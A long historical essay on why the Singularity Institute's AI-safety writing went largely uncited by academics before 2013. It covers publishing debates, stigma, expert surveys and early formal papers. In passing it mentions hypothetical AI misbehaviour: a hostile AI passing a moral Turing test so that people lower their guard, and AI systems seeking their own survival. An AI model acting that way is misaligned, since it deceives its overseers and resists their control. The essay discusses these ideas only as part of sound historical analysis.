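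But Dai's discovery also suggests that the imagined specialist may have been right to stop reading. When Dai asked what Yudkowsky had added to the existing theories, Muehlhauser replied that he had only meant that the work was valuable in general. He called Yudkowsky's theory more ambitious than any other of its type and probably more problematic for that reason, and he did not know whether it escaped the usual objections. One of these objections concerns the idea of a fully informed self. Rosati doubted that one person could grasp what it is like to live many very different lives, since understanding a life depends partly on who is living it.

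Whether such objections damage *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* depends on its purpose. A commenter on a later *LessWrong* post about the question, *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2012), noted that philosophers use ideal advisors to define what is good, while *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* needs only a workable approximation to it. Some criticisms may therefore carry over and others may not. This would have been a reasonable topic for a journal paper in 2004, and a referee would probably have insisted that Yudkowsky address it. Publishing in the standard form would then have required him to develop the argument further as well as reword it.

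The two sides may also have been working on different subjects. In the same month Muehlhauser posted *A Brief Overview of Machine Ethics* (2011), which pointed readers to a dozen papers. One reader went through several of them and was unimpressed. One paper proposed a moral version of the Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its answers to moral questions from a human's. The reader objected that a hostile AI would pass whenever passing made people lower their guard. Another paper described a household care robot that keeps its owner alive by monitoring signs such as hunger and blood sugar. That paper might well help someone build the robot, but it has little bearing on a machine that can outwit its makers.

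Muehlhauser didn't dispute much of this. He replied that most of the literature in almost any subject is of little use, and that he was looking for the exceptions. He was bothered that the Institute had never explained in detail why the published proposals would fail, and complained that it was "just talking a different language" from the professionals. He was right that the Institute could have written such rebuttals, and machine ethicists would have had reason to answer them. But adopting the professionals' vocabulary could not have made the control of superhuman AI relevant to someone designing a care robot.

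### Muehlhauser's changes of mind

Muehlhauser moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in April 2011 and soon heard the arguments against publishing in journals. His second post listed them briefly: work on websites seemed to have had more readers and more effect, journal articles took time and money, journals were biased against novel work, and it was easier to influence academics who had already made their way through the system. That December, in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011), he added that journals delay publication by four months to two years, and that authors spend dozens of hours adjusting sentences after working out the important ideas. He estimated that the Institute had ideas ready for 30 to 40 papers but too few people to write them up. He said that most of what it published should be blog posts and working papers.

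He described the Polymath Project as a model. In that project, the mathematician Tim Gowers invited anyone to help solve a hard problem on his blog. In 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably solved it. The example supports fast, open discussion, but it also supports Muehlhauser's earlier position, because the participants later wrote up their proof for a leading mathematics journal.

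Muehlhauser was less settled in his view than he seemed in the video. When a viewer warned in the comments that people would think the Institute lacked rigour as long as it published so little, Muehlhauser agreed emphatically and said he talked "almost non-stop" inside the organisation about the need to publish. In June 2012 he wrote on *LessWrong* that he no longer agreed with either of his 2011 posts.

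He did not list the claims he was withdrawing, but his other comments in that discussion make the change fairly clear. He still believed that busy people use peer review to decide what to read, and he pointed out that famous physicists receive several supposed theories of everything each month. He still complained that *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* cited nobody, although philosophers had discussed its subject for centuries. But he now denied that progress on Friendly AI depended on papers. He said that researchers made progress in conversation and on mailing lists, and that a three-hour talk could cover more ground than a 20-page article.

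Muehlhauser thought papers also attracted capable outsiders, earned credibility and forced authors to write clearly. The Institute could post drafts on its own website immediately and take them elsewhere if a journal demanded thirty hours of pointless revision. He had changed his mind about how research gets done and how much effort journals deserve, but not about why academics did not read the Institute's work.

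### What should have happened if the explanation is right

If venue and language were the main obstacles, the same ideas should have attracted citations once they were published in a standard form and venue. The cases from before 2013 are few and mixed. Russell and Norvig cited Yudkowsky's chapter in the Oxford volume, which had the right sort of publisher. In April 2011, a commenter noted that both of his Oxford chapters already had more citations on Google Scholar than his much older online introduction to Bayesian reasoning, a standard method of updating beliefs on evidence. That fits the prediction, although the texts cover different subjects and Bostrom's name as editor may have helped. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* fits less well, because few authors cited it even though Springer published it, but it was hardly in standard form.

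Nick Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics* (2010) comes close to separating the effects of language and venue. It restates Yudkowsky's proposal for an audience of machine ethicists and compares it with their methods for building "artificial moral agents", but the Institute published the paper itself. Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter had both the standard language and an academic publisher, but it came out too late to do much for the Institute's record before 2013.

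The prediction is also weaker for mainstream AI researchers than for philosophers. Muehlhauser recommended *Minds and Machines*, *IEEE Intelligent Systems* and the *International Journal of Applied Philosophy* for *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He believed that researchers working towards general AI read the first two, but admitted he did not know how to publish in mathematics or computer science. A well-written journal version of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* would probably have brought the Institute more philosophical critics by 2012. The Institute would have needed a different paper, containing something machine-learning researchers could use, to reach that group.

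## The explanation that the Institute was not writing for academics

In his advice, Muehlhauser assumed that the Institute wanted academics to read its work. Yudkowsky replied in the comments beneath *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* that he, at least, was not writing for philosophers. If the Institute's policy was not to write for academics in general, the missing citations need less explaining, because academics were not the intended readers.

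### Yudkowsky's intended readers

Yudkowsky began by asking the other commenters whether they agreed that an author who published an idea in a philosophy journal, so that academics could discuss it without losing face, would still have to write a separate essay for anyone who wanted to understand it, philosophers included. Most respondents disagreed. One was baffled, because Yudkowsky had often cited academic philosophers, among them Chalmers and Derek Parfit. Muehlhauser asked whether Bostrom's journal articles needed translating too.

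Yudkowsky granted that Bostrom wrote clearly and that *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* needed rewriting. His question had been prompted by a paper by the philosopher David Sobel, which Muehlhauser had recommended as a major work on fully informed desires. Yudkowsky had hoped it would help him work out how to extrapolate a person's volition, but gave up after a couple of pages. He was not sure he wanted Friendly AI to become an academic subject in which people earn prestige by being hard to read. Muehlhauser agreed that Sobel's paper was a poor model, but thought it was too late to keep academics out, since they were already building a field under the name machine ethics.

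Yudkowsky then said that the Institute cared about reaching only two groups, the general public and competent researchers working on artificial general intelligence. He thought it could probably ignore anything written for other philosophers, and that a philosopher with something to contribute could "rewrite it in English". He would also reject any work that did not assume that moral terms can be analysed as statements about the natural world, because nobody could turn such work into a computer program. He saw some case for reaching his intended audience indirectly, through philosophy journals, as long as nobody mistook this for the goal.

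This explanation accounts better for the lack of citations from philosophers than for the lack of citations from AI researchers. One of Yudkowsky's two audiences was people who could build a general AI, and many of them worked in universities or published in academic outlets. Muehlhauser immediately objected that such people read the journals he had been recommending. The word "competent" also makes the claim hard to test, since anyone who ignored the Institute could later be called incompetent and excluded from the audience.

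Yudkowsky had also sometimes written for academics. *Creating Friendly AI* asked for comments from academics in 2001, and his two chapters for the Oxford volume were plainly meant for scholars as well as the public.

### Who could have written the papers

Another commenter in the same thread wondered why the Institute was not already following Muehlhauser's advice when it was trying so hard to be taken seriously. Yudkowsky answered, this time without mentioning audiences, that the only people at the Institute who could write such papers were himself and Carl Shulman, a research fellow. Yudkowsky was busy with a book, and Shulman was writing papers, though perhaps not on this subject. A professor might be able to supervise a younger researcher through the work, but Yudkowsky didn't think it would be easy to hire one.

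The two answers are compatible, but the second would have been true even if the Institute had badly wanted academic readers. A few weeks later, a commenter on *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* gave a harsher version of it, paraphrasing a speaker at a sceptics' conference who said that people who haven't passed peer review almost certainly can't, whatever they say about having better things to do. That is too harsh on Yudkowsky, who had placed two chapters with Oxford University Press and would have a conference paper out with Springer that year, but it is closer to the truth about the Institute as a whole.

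In February 2011, shortly before these exchanges, Karnofsky (2011), who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the Institute. His published notes show what the staff were doing instead. Yudkowsky was turning his blog essays into two books on rationality. Michael Vassar, the president, was planning a panel of experts to make sense of confusing research on subjects such as nutrition. Murray ran the visiting fellows programme. The Institute spent about $500,000 a year, took in somewhat more, and had no immediate plans for extra money.

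The Institute could have looked for someone to write papers. Muehlhauser noticed that it seemed to employ nobody trained mainly in philosophy. He thought it had been wise to spend its money on mathematicians and fundraisers instead. Much of the inability Yudkowsky described therefore came from earlier decisions about whom to hire and what to have them work on.

The interview also suggests that the Institute as a whole had not decided to do without academics. Anna Salamon and Shulman were trying to get its ideas published wherever in academia they might fit, and the research fellow Peter de Blanc was aiming for a conference on general AI. The staff said they wanted more prestige and more contact with other intellectuals. When Karnofsky complained that they had little impressive to show, they blamed changes of direction, such as Yudkowsky's decision to abandon the Flare programming language.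 They did not say that they had never sought such achievements. Yudkowsky's remark about two audiences describes his own attitude in 2011 fairly well, but describes his colleagues' aims poorly.

### Whether credentials would have helped

Yudkowsky had earlier doubted that academic respectability was worth the effort. In *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008), he discussed people who heard his views on superintelligence and replied that he had no doctorate. Others advised him to get one so that people would listen, which he considered a bad reason to do so.

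In Yudkowsky's account, the listener rejects the idea before thinking about it, because it resembles something familiar such as science fiction or a doomsday cult. When asked why, the listener looks for a respectable-sounding reason and settles on Yudkowsky's lack of a doctorate. Yudkowsky used "true" rejection to mean whatever actually caused the listener to dismiss the idea, which may differ from the best argument against it. He pointed out that nobody raised this objection to his writing about human reasoning, though he had no doctorate then either. He expected that if he earned one, the same people would say that lots of people have doctorates and that he should come back with tenure at a major university. He guessed that credentials alone would begin to outweigh a stranger's first impression at around the level of a Nobel Prize.

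Yudkowsky's example was Eric Drexler, who proposed building machines on the scale of molecules. Critics asked Drexler for technical details or told him to come back with a doctorate. He spent six years on the details, earned the degree under the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and turned the work into a book, *Nanosystems*. As far as Yudkowsky had heard, none of those critics changed their minds.

The essay gives a believable account of how strangers react to an odd idea, but this may not explain the lack of citations, because citing a text demands much less than believing it. A specialist who thought Drexler was wrong could cite *Nanosystems* and say where the calculations failed. Nobody could do that with a vision that lacked the details. The comparison with Yudkowsky's writing on human reasoning is also weaker than it looks, because much of that writing explained published psychology. Readers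 could look up the research, so they needed a credential less than they did for a forecast about superhuman machines. One of the essay's first commenters added that an objection need not have a single true cause. The missing degree might have mattered a little alongside other reasons.

Yudkowsky was willing to deal with universities on some terms. The essay originally ended with a postscript saying that he had an unpublished theory of problems like Newcomb's and would gladly write it up as a doctoral thesis if a professor would let him. When *LessWrong* reran the essay in December 2012 as *[SEQ RERUN] Is That Your True Rejection?*, a commenter quoted the postscript and asked whether anyone had made the offer. By then the Institute had released the theory in its own report, *Timeless Decision Theory*.

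### The dispute over papers in 2012

Alyssa Vance made the most thorough argument against writing papers in *Why Academic Papers Are A Terrible Discussion Forum*, posted on *LessWrong* on 20 June 2012. Some of her eleven reasons were practical. Papers take months or years to appear, most people outside universities can't access them, and hardly anyone reads them. Vance had studied mathematics as an undergraduate and could not understand even the titles of most new papers in the subject. She also thought that academia selects for conformity, and that neither the Institute's community nor its ideas had come from it.

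Vance's most pointed reason was that most of the Institute's recent papers made informal philosophical arguments and neither reported experiments nor proved theorems. Books, magazines and blog posts had convinced her of such arguments, but she could not think of a time when a paper had.

Muehlhauser replied the same day, in the comments where he also withdrew his two 2011 posts. He agreed that papers were a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI and that nearly all the discussion took place elsewhere, but the practical complaints did not trouble him. Far more people read the Institute's papers on its own website than in journals or academic books. Reviewers could be a nuisance, and he expected that *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine, might reject an article by him and Bostrom as too philosophical. But he thought reviewers' comments had made two of his book chapters much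 better.

He disputed the claim that papers persuade nobody. He had been surveying people who worked on threats to human survival, and Yudkowsky's two Oxford chapters or Bostrom's article *Astronomical Waste* had strongly influenced many of them. When Vance asked who they were, he named Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny and said he did not yet have permission to name the others. Both had come to the subject through Bostrom's article, so their examples support the view that papers can persuade people, but not that the Institute's own papers did.

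Vance was not satisfied. She argued that if researchers prefer conversation to papers, that is evidence against papers in every field. She added that the Institute would never have much academic prestige anyway, because few of its people belonged to elite universities. She also doubted that the busy people who refused to read unreviewed work would take the Institute seriously if it passed review. Here she linked to *Is That Your True Rejection?*, extending to peer review an argument Yudkowsky had made only about doctorates.

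Muehlhauser answered that he wanted certain people to think the Institute credible enough to be worth reading, and did not need the respect of academia as a whole. He said many of these people cared less about an author's university than about whether the argument was clear and referred to related work. He asked Vance to imagine a busy academic who receives *Creating Friendly AI* from one person and a recent, fully referenced paper on machine ethics from another. Vance had suggested well-organised blog posts with references as an easier substitute. Muehlhauser replied that these would take more work than she supposed, and that Yudkowsky found that kind of writing very difficult.

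His last point makes the choice of blogs look less strategic, since the Institute's main writer was also avoiding something he found hard. Muehlhauser gave reasons for publishing papers, such as recruitment and credibility, but remarked that it had not occurred to him to list original research. By then he was writing for academics, but mainly as possible recruits and supporters. A paper can serve that purpose without giving other researchers anything to use.

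Vance's case also relied on a doubtful assumption about what papers are for. In a discussion of her post on Hacker News, a technology discussion site, one commenter said that advanced researchers do not use papers as a forum either. According to the commenter, they talk in offices and at conferences, and the papers are little more than archives of those discussions. An experimental psychologist made much the same point on *LessWrong*. If they were right, the Institute's researchers worked much as academics do, except that academics then write up the results for people who were not part of the discussions. Another commenter noted that an idea has to enter the academic literature only once, because other authors can then cite it without its originators' help.

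### Work that was kept back

Some people at the Institute also worried that publication could do harm. When Karnofsky asked about patents and commercial products, the staff replied that releasing knowledge useful for building any general AI could be dangerous, because they wanted a Friendly AI to be built before an unfriendly one. Karnofsky doubted this and argued that a team with rare insight should be able to prove its ability by selling something harmless, such as speech recognition or translation software. The staff broadly disagreed but said they were still debating the matter.

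They made this argument about patents and products, and in the same conversation they described their efforts to publish more papers. Muehlhauser's replies to Vance are a clearer sign of secrecy. He said Yudkowsky had done some work with Marcello Herreshoff "that we can never tell you about", and gave this as an example of something that would not convince outsiders that the Institute could do research. He did not say what the work was about or why it was secret.

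Other work stayed unpublished for ordinary reasons. Yudkowsky was openly offering his decision theory as a thesis in 2008, two years before the full report, and Muehlhauser had dozens of papers that still needed someone to write them. MIRI did not adopt a formal policy of keeping research private until years later. Secrecy may have kept something important out of the record before 2013, but it cannot explain why academics did not cite the hundreds of pages that anyone could download.

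### What the Institute gained and lost

Writing for the public brought in people and money. The visiting fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month, and the staff told Karnofsky that it had almost paid for itself in donations. Peter Thiel had given $250,000 over the previous year, between a third and a half of the Institute's income. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days looking around the San Francisco Bay Area for someone with a good rebuttal of the Institute's ideas, found nobody, and become a donor.

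Tallinn's search is weaker evidence for those ideas than it sounds. Karnofsky also knew of few decisive answers to the Institute's arguments, but he suggested that this might be because the people best placed to find them were more or less ignoring the Institute. A serious mistake in an argument can go unnoticed for years if specialists never examine it. The Institute made such mistakes harder to discover by writing for readers who were mostly sympathetic or untrained.

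The approach also lost the Institute some support. Karnofsky accepted many of its controversial premises, including the danger from unfriendly AI, but he was far from believing that it had the right team. He wanted achievements that outsiders could recognise, such as publications.

The Institute also gave away credit. One reason Muehlhauser gave in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* was that Shulman could influence established academics by working with them on their papers. When a commenter asked whether such papers would count as the Institute's own, Muehlhauser said that Shulman usually appeared in the acknowledgements, not as a co-author. Citation indexes do not count acknowledgements. Another commenter proposed extending the arrangement so that the Future of Humanity Institute wrote for journals while the Singularity Institute did other things. This might have spread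 the ideas efficiently, but later researchers would then have cited Bostrom and his colleagues for them.

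## The explanation that the subject carried a stigma

An academic who found and understood the Institute's work may still have feared that colleagues would laugh at them for citing it. On this view, AI researchers avoided the subject itself, so better papers in better journals would not have helped much.

Several things could have put AI researchers off the Institute's work. They had grown wary of talk about human-level machines after decades of failed promises. The word "Singularity" was associated with science fiction and religion. A new name could weaken those associations, but not the wariness left by the field's history. The Institute was also not affiliated with a university, and it had a self-taught founder and a devoted online following.

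Researchers could also have left the work uncited because they thought it was weak. One way to tell is to find out whether those who dismissed it had read it, since someone who reads an argument and finds it weak is not avoiding it out of embarrassment.

### Promises that failed

In the 1950s the founders of AI set out to make machines that could simulate every feature of intelligence. Müller and Bostrom recall in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that promises of human-level AI within a few decades soon followed. By the time they wrote, most researchers treated general AI as a distant guiding idea and worked on narrower problems.

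Müller, a philosopher, and Bostrom also collected earlier polls, including one from 1972 by the British AI researcher Donald Michie. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists about the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, and most of the rest thought it substantial. So researchers were not yet too embarrassed to ask about the risk or to call it substantial. The Lighthill report, an influential and hostile review of AI research in Britain, came out in 1973.

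In 2006 many prominent AI researchers met at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary. The organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 said it would take more than fifty years and another 50 said it would never happen. The Institute could expect little interest from such an audience, even under a different name. But the answers are not evidence of stigma, because a researcher who expects no human-level AI for a century has a good reason not to work on controlling it.

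I. J. Good's case also counts against stigma as the whole explanation. He was an eminent statistician writing in 1965, before the worst of AI's disappointments, and he did not call the intelligence explosion the Singularity. Yet Chalmers (2010) wrote in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* that Good's article went largely unappreciated at the time. Academics evidently ignored the idea before Kurzweil or the Institute became associated with it.

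### What the word brought to mind

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term "singularity" in this sense in 1983, and Kurzweil made it famous with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The idea also has clear religious overtones. People who wrote about the Singularity described a coming event that would transform the world, and some hoped to live on afterwards as computer programs. When the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published a set of commentaries on Chalmers's article, one traced links with science fiction and another with theology. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers found both fascinating but said that very few of the works involve machines that design better machines.

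By 2012 the stigma was familiar enough for a blogger to argue against it. *The Singularity: Overview and Framework* (2012), a post on the blog *Philosophical Disquisitions*, observed that some people derided the idea of the singularity, and it asked why such an important possibility should deserve derision.

Before the Institute was renamed, one of its members worried in a *LessWrong* post, *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*, that the word "Singularity" was keeping away the people the Institute most wanted to reach. A friend in Britain never used the word when discussing the risks of AI, because people he knew thought Kurzweil's version of the idea "a bit mental". The post also described an AI researcher who saw the word and sent back a critique of Kurzweil's curves of technological change, apparently without reading the Institute's short summary.

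These are only two anecdotes, and both come from someone who was already considering a new name for the Institute. The second is still the clearest known case of a researcher dismissing the Institute's work without reading it. That dismissal reflected confusion as much as stigma, since the researcher was attacking a forecast of steady exponential progress that the Institute's argument did not depend on.

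### The standing of the Institute

Some people, such as Karnofsky, took the subject seriously but had doubts about the organisation. In GiveWell's blog post *Singularity Summit* (2010), he called it a shame that so many people laughed off discussion of AI's risks, but he thought the Institute was a weak choice for donors. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an edited telephone transcript from May of that year, he said that the Institute's team had few technical credentials. Tallinn replied that he had been programming for most of his life and could vouch for the team's intelligence and grasp of the problem.

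In the same conversation Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead developer of general AI. Looks had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". At least one AI developer in industry, then, did not fear that praising Yudkowsky openly would hurt his reputation, though he seems to have expected his colleagues to find the admission unpleasant.

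The Singularity Summit is further evidence that some established researchers were willing to associate publicly with the Institute. Its early speakers included Douglas Hofstadter, Sebastian Thrun, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig, who had little need of the publicity but still spoke at an Institute event with "Singularity" in its name. However, giving a talk commits a scientist to less than a citation does, because a speaker can be a sceptic, and speaking at an event does not imply that they rely on the host's research.

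### Chalmers and his critics

Chalmers wrote his 2010 article because the Institute had invited him to speak at the 2009 Summit. He thought the intelligence explosion should have greatly interested philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers, but noted that it had not. Most of the discussion had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at the Institute's workshops. He listed a few academic exceptions, including Bostrom, Hanson, Hofstadter and Moravec. In one sentence, he suggested that the idea's "highly speculative flavor" may have made academics resist it.

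Chalmers's own article partly tests that guess. He put "Singularity" in the title, cited Yudkowsky and argued that, unless something intervenes, human-level AI will arrive within centuries and machines far beyond human level will follow. He also had a chair in philosophy and a journal to publish in. The article drew 26 commentaries, eight of them by AI researchers. Neither the word nor the subject kept these academics from responding to a leading philosopher, which suggests that the Institute's own standing was part of the reason researchers did not cite its work.

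Chalmers counted about four commentators who endorsed the singularity, about eleven who were sympathetic, three who were mildly sceptical and seven who rejected it wholeheartedly. Six of the eight AI researchers among them endorsed it or were sympathetic. These researchers do not represent the field well, since they include Kurzweil and Goertzel, and a researcher who thought the topic ridiculous would probably not have contributed.

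The AI researcher Drew McDermott was one of the seven who rejected it. According to Chalmers, McDermott argued that a series of ever more intelligent machines may still approach a ceiling, because each improvement can be much smaller than the last. If the first step adds 10 points of intelligence and each later step adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 20. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series, because they require each generation to exceed the previous one by at least some fixed amount. McDermott could still doubt that real machines would keep making gains of that size, and Chalmers acknowledged that one could question the premise. The journal had printed a faulty draft of McDermott's paper after a misunderstanding with him, so the mistake about the definitions may not reflect his considered argument.

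McDermott also objected that no method of improvement can be extended forever. Chalmers replied that he needed such methods only for the short step from human-level AI to something slightly better, and that more intelligent systems would then find new methods. McDermott thought people should worry instead about environmental catastrophe, and after that about nuclear war. Chalmers answered that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it, which would still leave millions to work on the environment.

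McDermott was not avoiding the subject. He commented on Chalmers's article before publication and then disputed its premises in print. Chalmers was not a neutral judge of his own critics, but he thought that two other wholehearted sceptics, Selmer Bringsjord and Arkady Plotnitsky, had also addressed his arguments in detail, and that the remaining four had expressed their doubts without really doing so. In *The Singularity, Again*, a sympathetic philosophy blogger made a similar complaint about the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci's response to Chalmers, saying that Pigliucci had understood the argument very poorly.

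### The AAAI panel

The closest thing to an official view from mainstream AI researchers came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs one of the main conferences. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, none of them from the Institute. They included Horvitz, his co-chair Bart Selman of Cornell University, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz, and Thrun, who had spoken at the first Summit.

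After months of discussion by email and phone, the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, warned against taking the parallel too far. They wrote that the biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI researchers found the pace of their field somewhat disappointing.

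One of the panel's three subgroups examined the worry that people might lose control of AI. Horvitz and Selman attributed this worry to the general public, futurists and science-fiction writers. The members reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and were sceptical overall of the explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. They proposed telling people outside the field how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. But some members wanted research to define an intelligence explosion better, and expected technical work to clarify how likely it was and what it might lead to. The panel also saw value in methods for checking how complex systems will behave.

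Horvitz and Selman did not explain in the interim report why the members felt so comfortable. A final report was still to come in August 2009, and the version Springer reprinted in a 2012 book on the Singularity was the *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012). The chairs named Kurzweil and Isaac Asimov, but not Good, Yudkowsky or the Institute, so outsiders cannot tell whether any member had read the Institute's work. The panel's scepticism may have been well founded, but the public record does not include the reasoning behind it.

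Selman was franker in *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a talk about five years after the panel. He recalled that warnings about risk had come from outside AI, and that members had found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". The source of the warnings evidently affected how members received them. He added that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were at last beginning to see and hear. By his account, technical progress changed opinion more than any improvement in how outsiders presented the case. He also recommended "Friendly AI by design", with Russell's name beside it, so the Institute's phrase had become usable once a respected colleague supported it.

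### Experts who would not answer

Müller and Bostrom tried to avoid the stigma when they surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013. They left the words "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" out of their questions so that nobody would connect the survey with a particular group. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", a term they coined for a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

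| Group | Invited | Replied | Average chance given to an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on general AI | 111 | 72 (65%) | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 6% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 8% |

In all, 170 of 549 people (31 per cent) replied. The first two groups, who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had helped to organise, replied far more often than the others. Personal acquaintance probably explains much of the gap, though the Greek researchers received only a message to their mailing list, and highly cited professors ignore a lot of surveys.

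Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, let Müller and Bostrom print his refusal: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He considered all talk of imminent superintelligence misguided, and thought it showed no understanding of how AI research had failed. He refused because he had already reached a conclusion, not because he thought the subject was disreputable. He had published a book on what computers can't do in 1972 and was still writing about the question forty years later.

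Müller and Bostrom wondered how many others had not responded because they thought the same. They picked 28 non-respondents at random, 17 of them from the most-cited group, and urged each by personal e-mail to respond. Only three did. Two of these were from the most-cited group, and they expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than their colleagues did. Three responses are far too few to show what the non-respondents as a whole believed.

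The answers from the most-cited researchers are more informative. Their median estimate was an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2050. If it arrived, they gave on average an 8 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe and a further 13 per cent chance of an outcome that was bad on balance. The total of 21 per cent is lower than the 36 per cent among people from the general AI conferences, but researchers who found the idea ridiculous would probably have given a much lower figure. The replies were anonymous, whereas researchers of this rank almost never discussed such risks in their published papers. They may have been keeping an unfashionable worry to themselves, or they may have had no research to contribute on the matter. Those who agreed to answer may also have been more worried than those who didn't.

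### The new name

The organisation became MIRI in January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that it had agreed to change its name when Singularity University took over the Summit, to prevent confusion between the two organisations. This official reason had little to do with stigma. In market research for the new name, however, researchers said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and pointed out that an organisation's activities may change. MIRI therefore chose a name as bland as those of university laboratories, and considered it an advantage that the name revealed so little.

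Supporters were more open about the old name's drawbacks. The LessWrong user who relayed the news in *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence Research Institute* wrote that "Singularity" had more or less lost its meaning, and that newcomers would no longer start out with all kinds of weird associations. MIRI was still cautious about names in 2014, when it wanted to avoid words like "friendly" in the name of an online research forum.

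These decisions show that the organisation believed the stigma existed and was willing to give up its own vocabulary to escape it. They are weaker evidence of how strong the stigma was. In October 2014, nearly two years after the renaming, the critic and the defender who argued on Tumblr agreed that academics still seldom cited MIRI. Since MIRI turned to technical research at the same time as it changed its name, nobody can credit later improvements to the name alone.

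### Stigma or a reasoned judgement

The stigma explanation is flattering to an organisation that few people cite, because it blames the audience. Yudkowsky's essay about people's "true" reasons for rejecting an idea has the same drawback. If listeners reject an idea before thinking about it, any objection they give afterwards looks like an excuse, even if the objection is good.

There were good reasons to doubt the singularity hypothesis. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that they could keep improving themselves fast enough and for long enough to leave people far behind. One of his reasons is that discoveries become more expensive once researchers have made the easy ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States,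 but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. The Institute acknowledged this kind of problem in its 2010 overview. Thorstad wrote long after the period in question, but an AI researcher in 2005 could have had the same doubt without being embarrassed by the subject.

Asking who had read the work only partly separates the two explanations, because people with little time can sensibly ignore a claim that seems very improbable, and someone can read a text only to make fun of it. Still, researchers who had rejected the Institute's ideas on their merits should at least have known what those ideas were.

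A recent survey suggests that most AI researchers still do not know the Institute's ideas. Field (2025) e-mailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and received 111 responses for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Of the respondents, 77 per cent had never heard of Coherent Extrapolated Volition or had only heard the name, as had 80 per cent of the academics. The overall figure was 63 per cent for "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. People who knew that idea better were less inclined to think others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

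Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement. The reverse could also be true, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also gave each participant one of four short passages, including one by Russell on the risks of AI, and their opinions hardly changed, which is a reason to be cautious about the conclusion. The survey had a response rate of 10 per cent and took place more than a decade after the Institute's renaming, so it cannot show why anyone ignored *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* in 2004. But it does make it hard to believe that mainstream AI researchers as a body had studied the proposal and rejected it.

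A few technically trained people listened despite any embarrassment. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, took part in Karnofsky's 2011 conversation with Tallinn. He understood the case for being careful about remote dangers and did not mock it, but the terms "friendly AI" and "unfriendly AI" seemed to him so vague that they would probably not apply to whatever actually happened.

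## The explanation that there was too little formal work to cite

Other technically trained readers besides Amodei also found the Institute vague. On this explanation, AI researchers did not cite its work because it contained hardly any formal results they could use in their own papers. Even a researcher who found the Institute's papers, understood their language and was not embarrassed by the subject could still have had nothing to cite.

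### The organisation's own count

In MIRI's review of 2013, Muehlhauser listed the Institute's public research on Friendly AI from 2000 to 2012 as a few non-technical works such as *Creating Friendly AI* and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, some philosophical writing on timeless decision theory, and three "somewhat technical" papers by Peter de Blanc and Daniel Dewey. He left out work that the Institute had hosted but not produced, such as the decision theory that Wei Dai and others developed on *LessWrong*. Muehlhauser had just steered the organisation towards technical research, so he had some motive to play down the earlier work, but nobody seems to have proposed a longer list.

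De Blanc wrote two of the three papers. The first, from 2009, is about an agent that considers every world a computer could simulate and picks the plan with the best average result. That average may not exist. Suppose one possible world has a probability of 1/2 and a value of 2, the next a probability of 1/4 and a value of 4, and so on. Each world adds 1 to the average, which grows without limit, and the agent cannot rank two plans that are both infinitely good. De Blanc proved that, under certain assumptions, no plan has a definite average result for such an agent unless there is a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be.

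De Blanc's 2011 paper is about what he called ontological crises, in which an AI has a goal that refers to something in its picture of the world and then learns that the picture is wrong. For example, a machine told to conserve a heat fluid may learn that heat is the motion of particles, and would then have to decide what to do. De Blanc argued that such a machine needs a definite procedure for translating its old goal into its new picture, and he tried some candidate procedures on small examples. A mathematician could work on the problem in either paper without accepting any claims about the Singularity.

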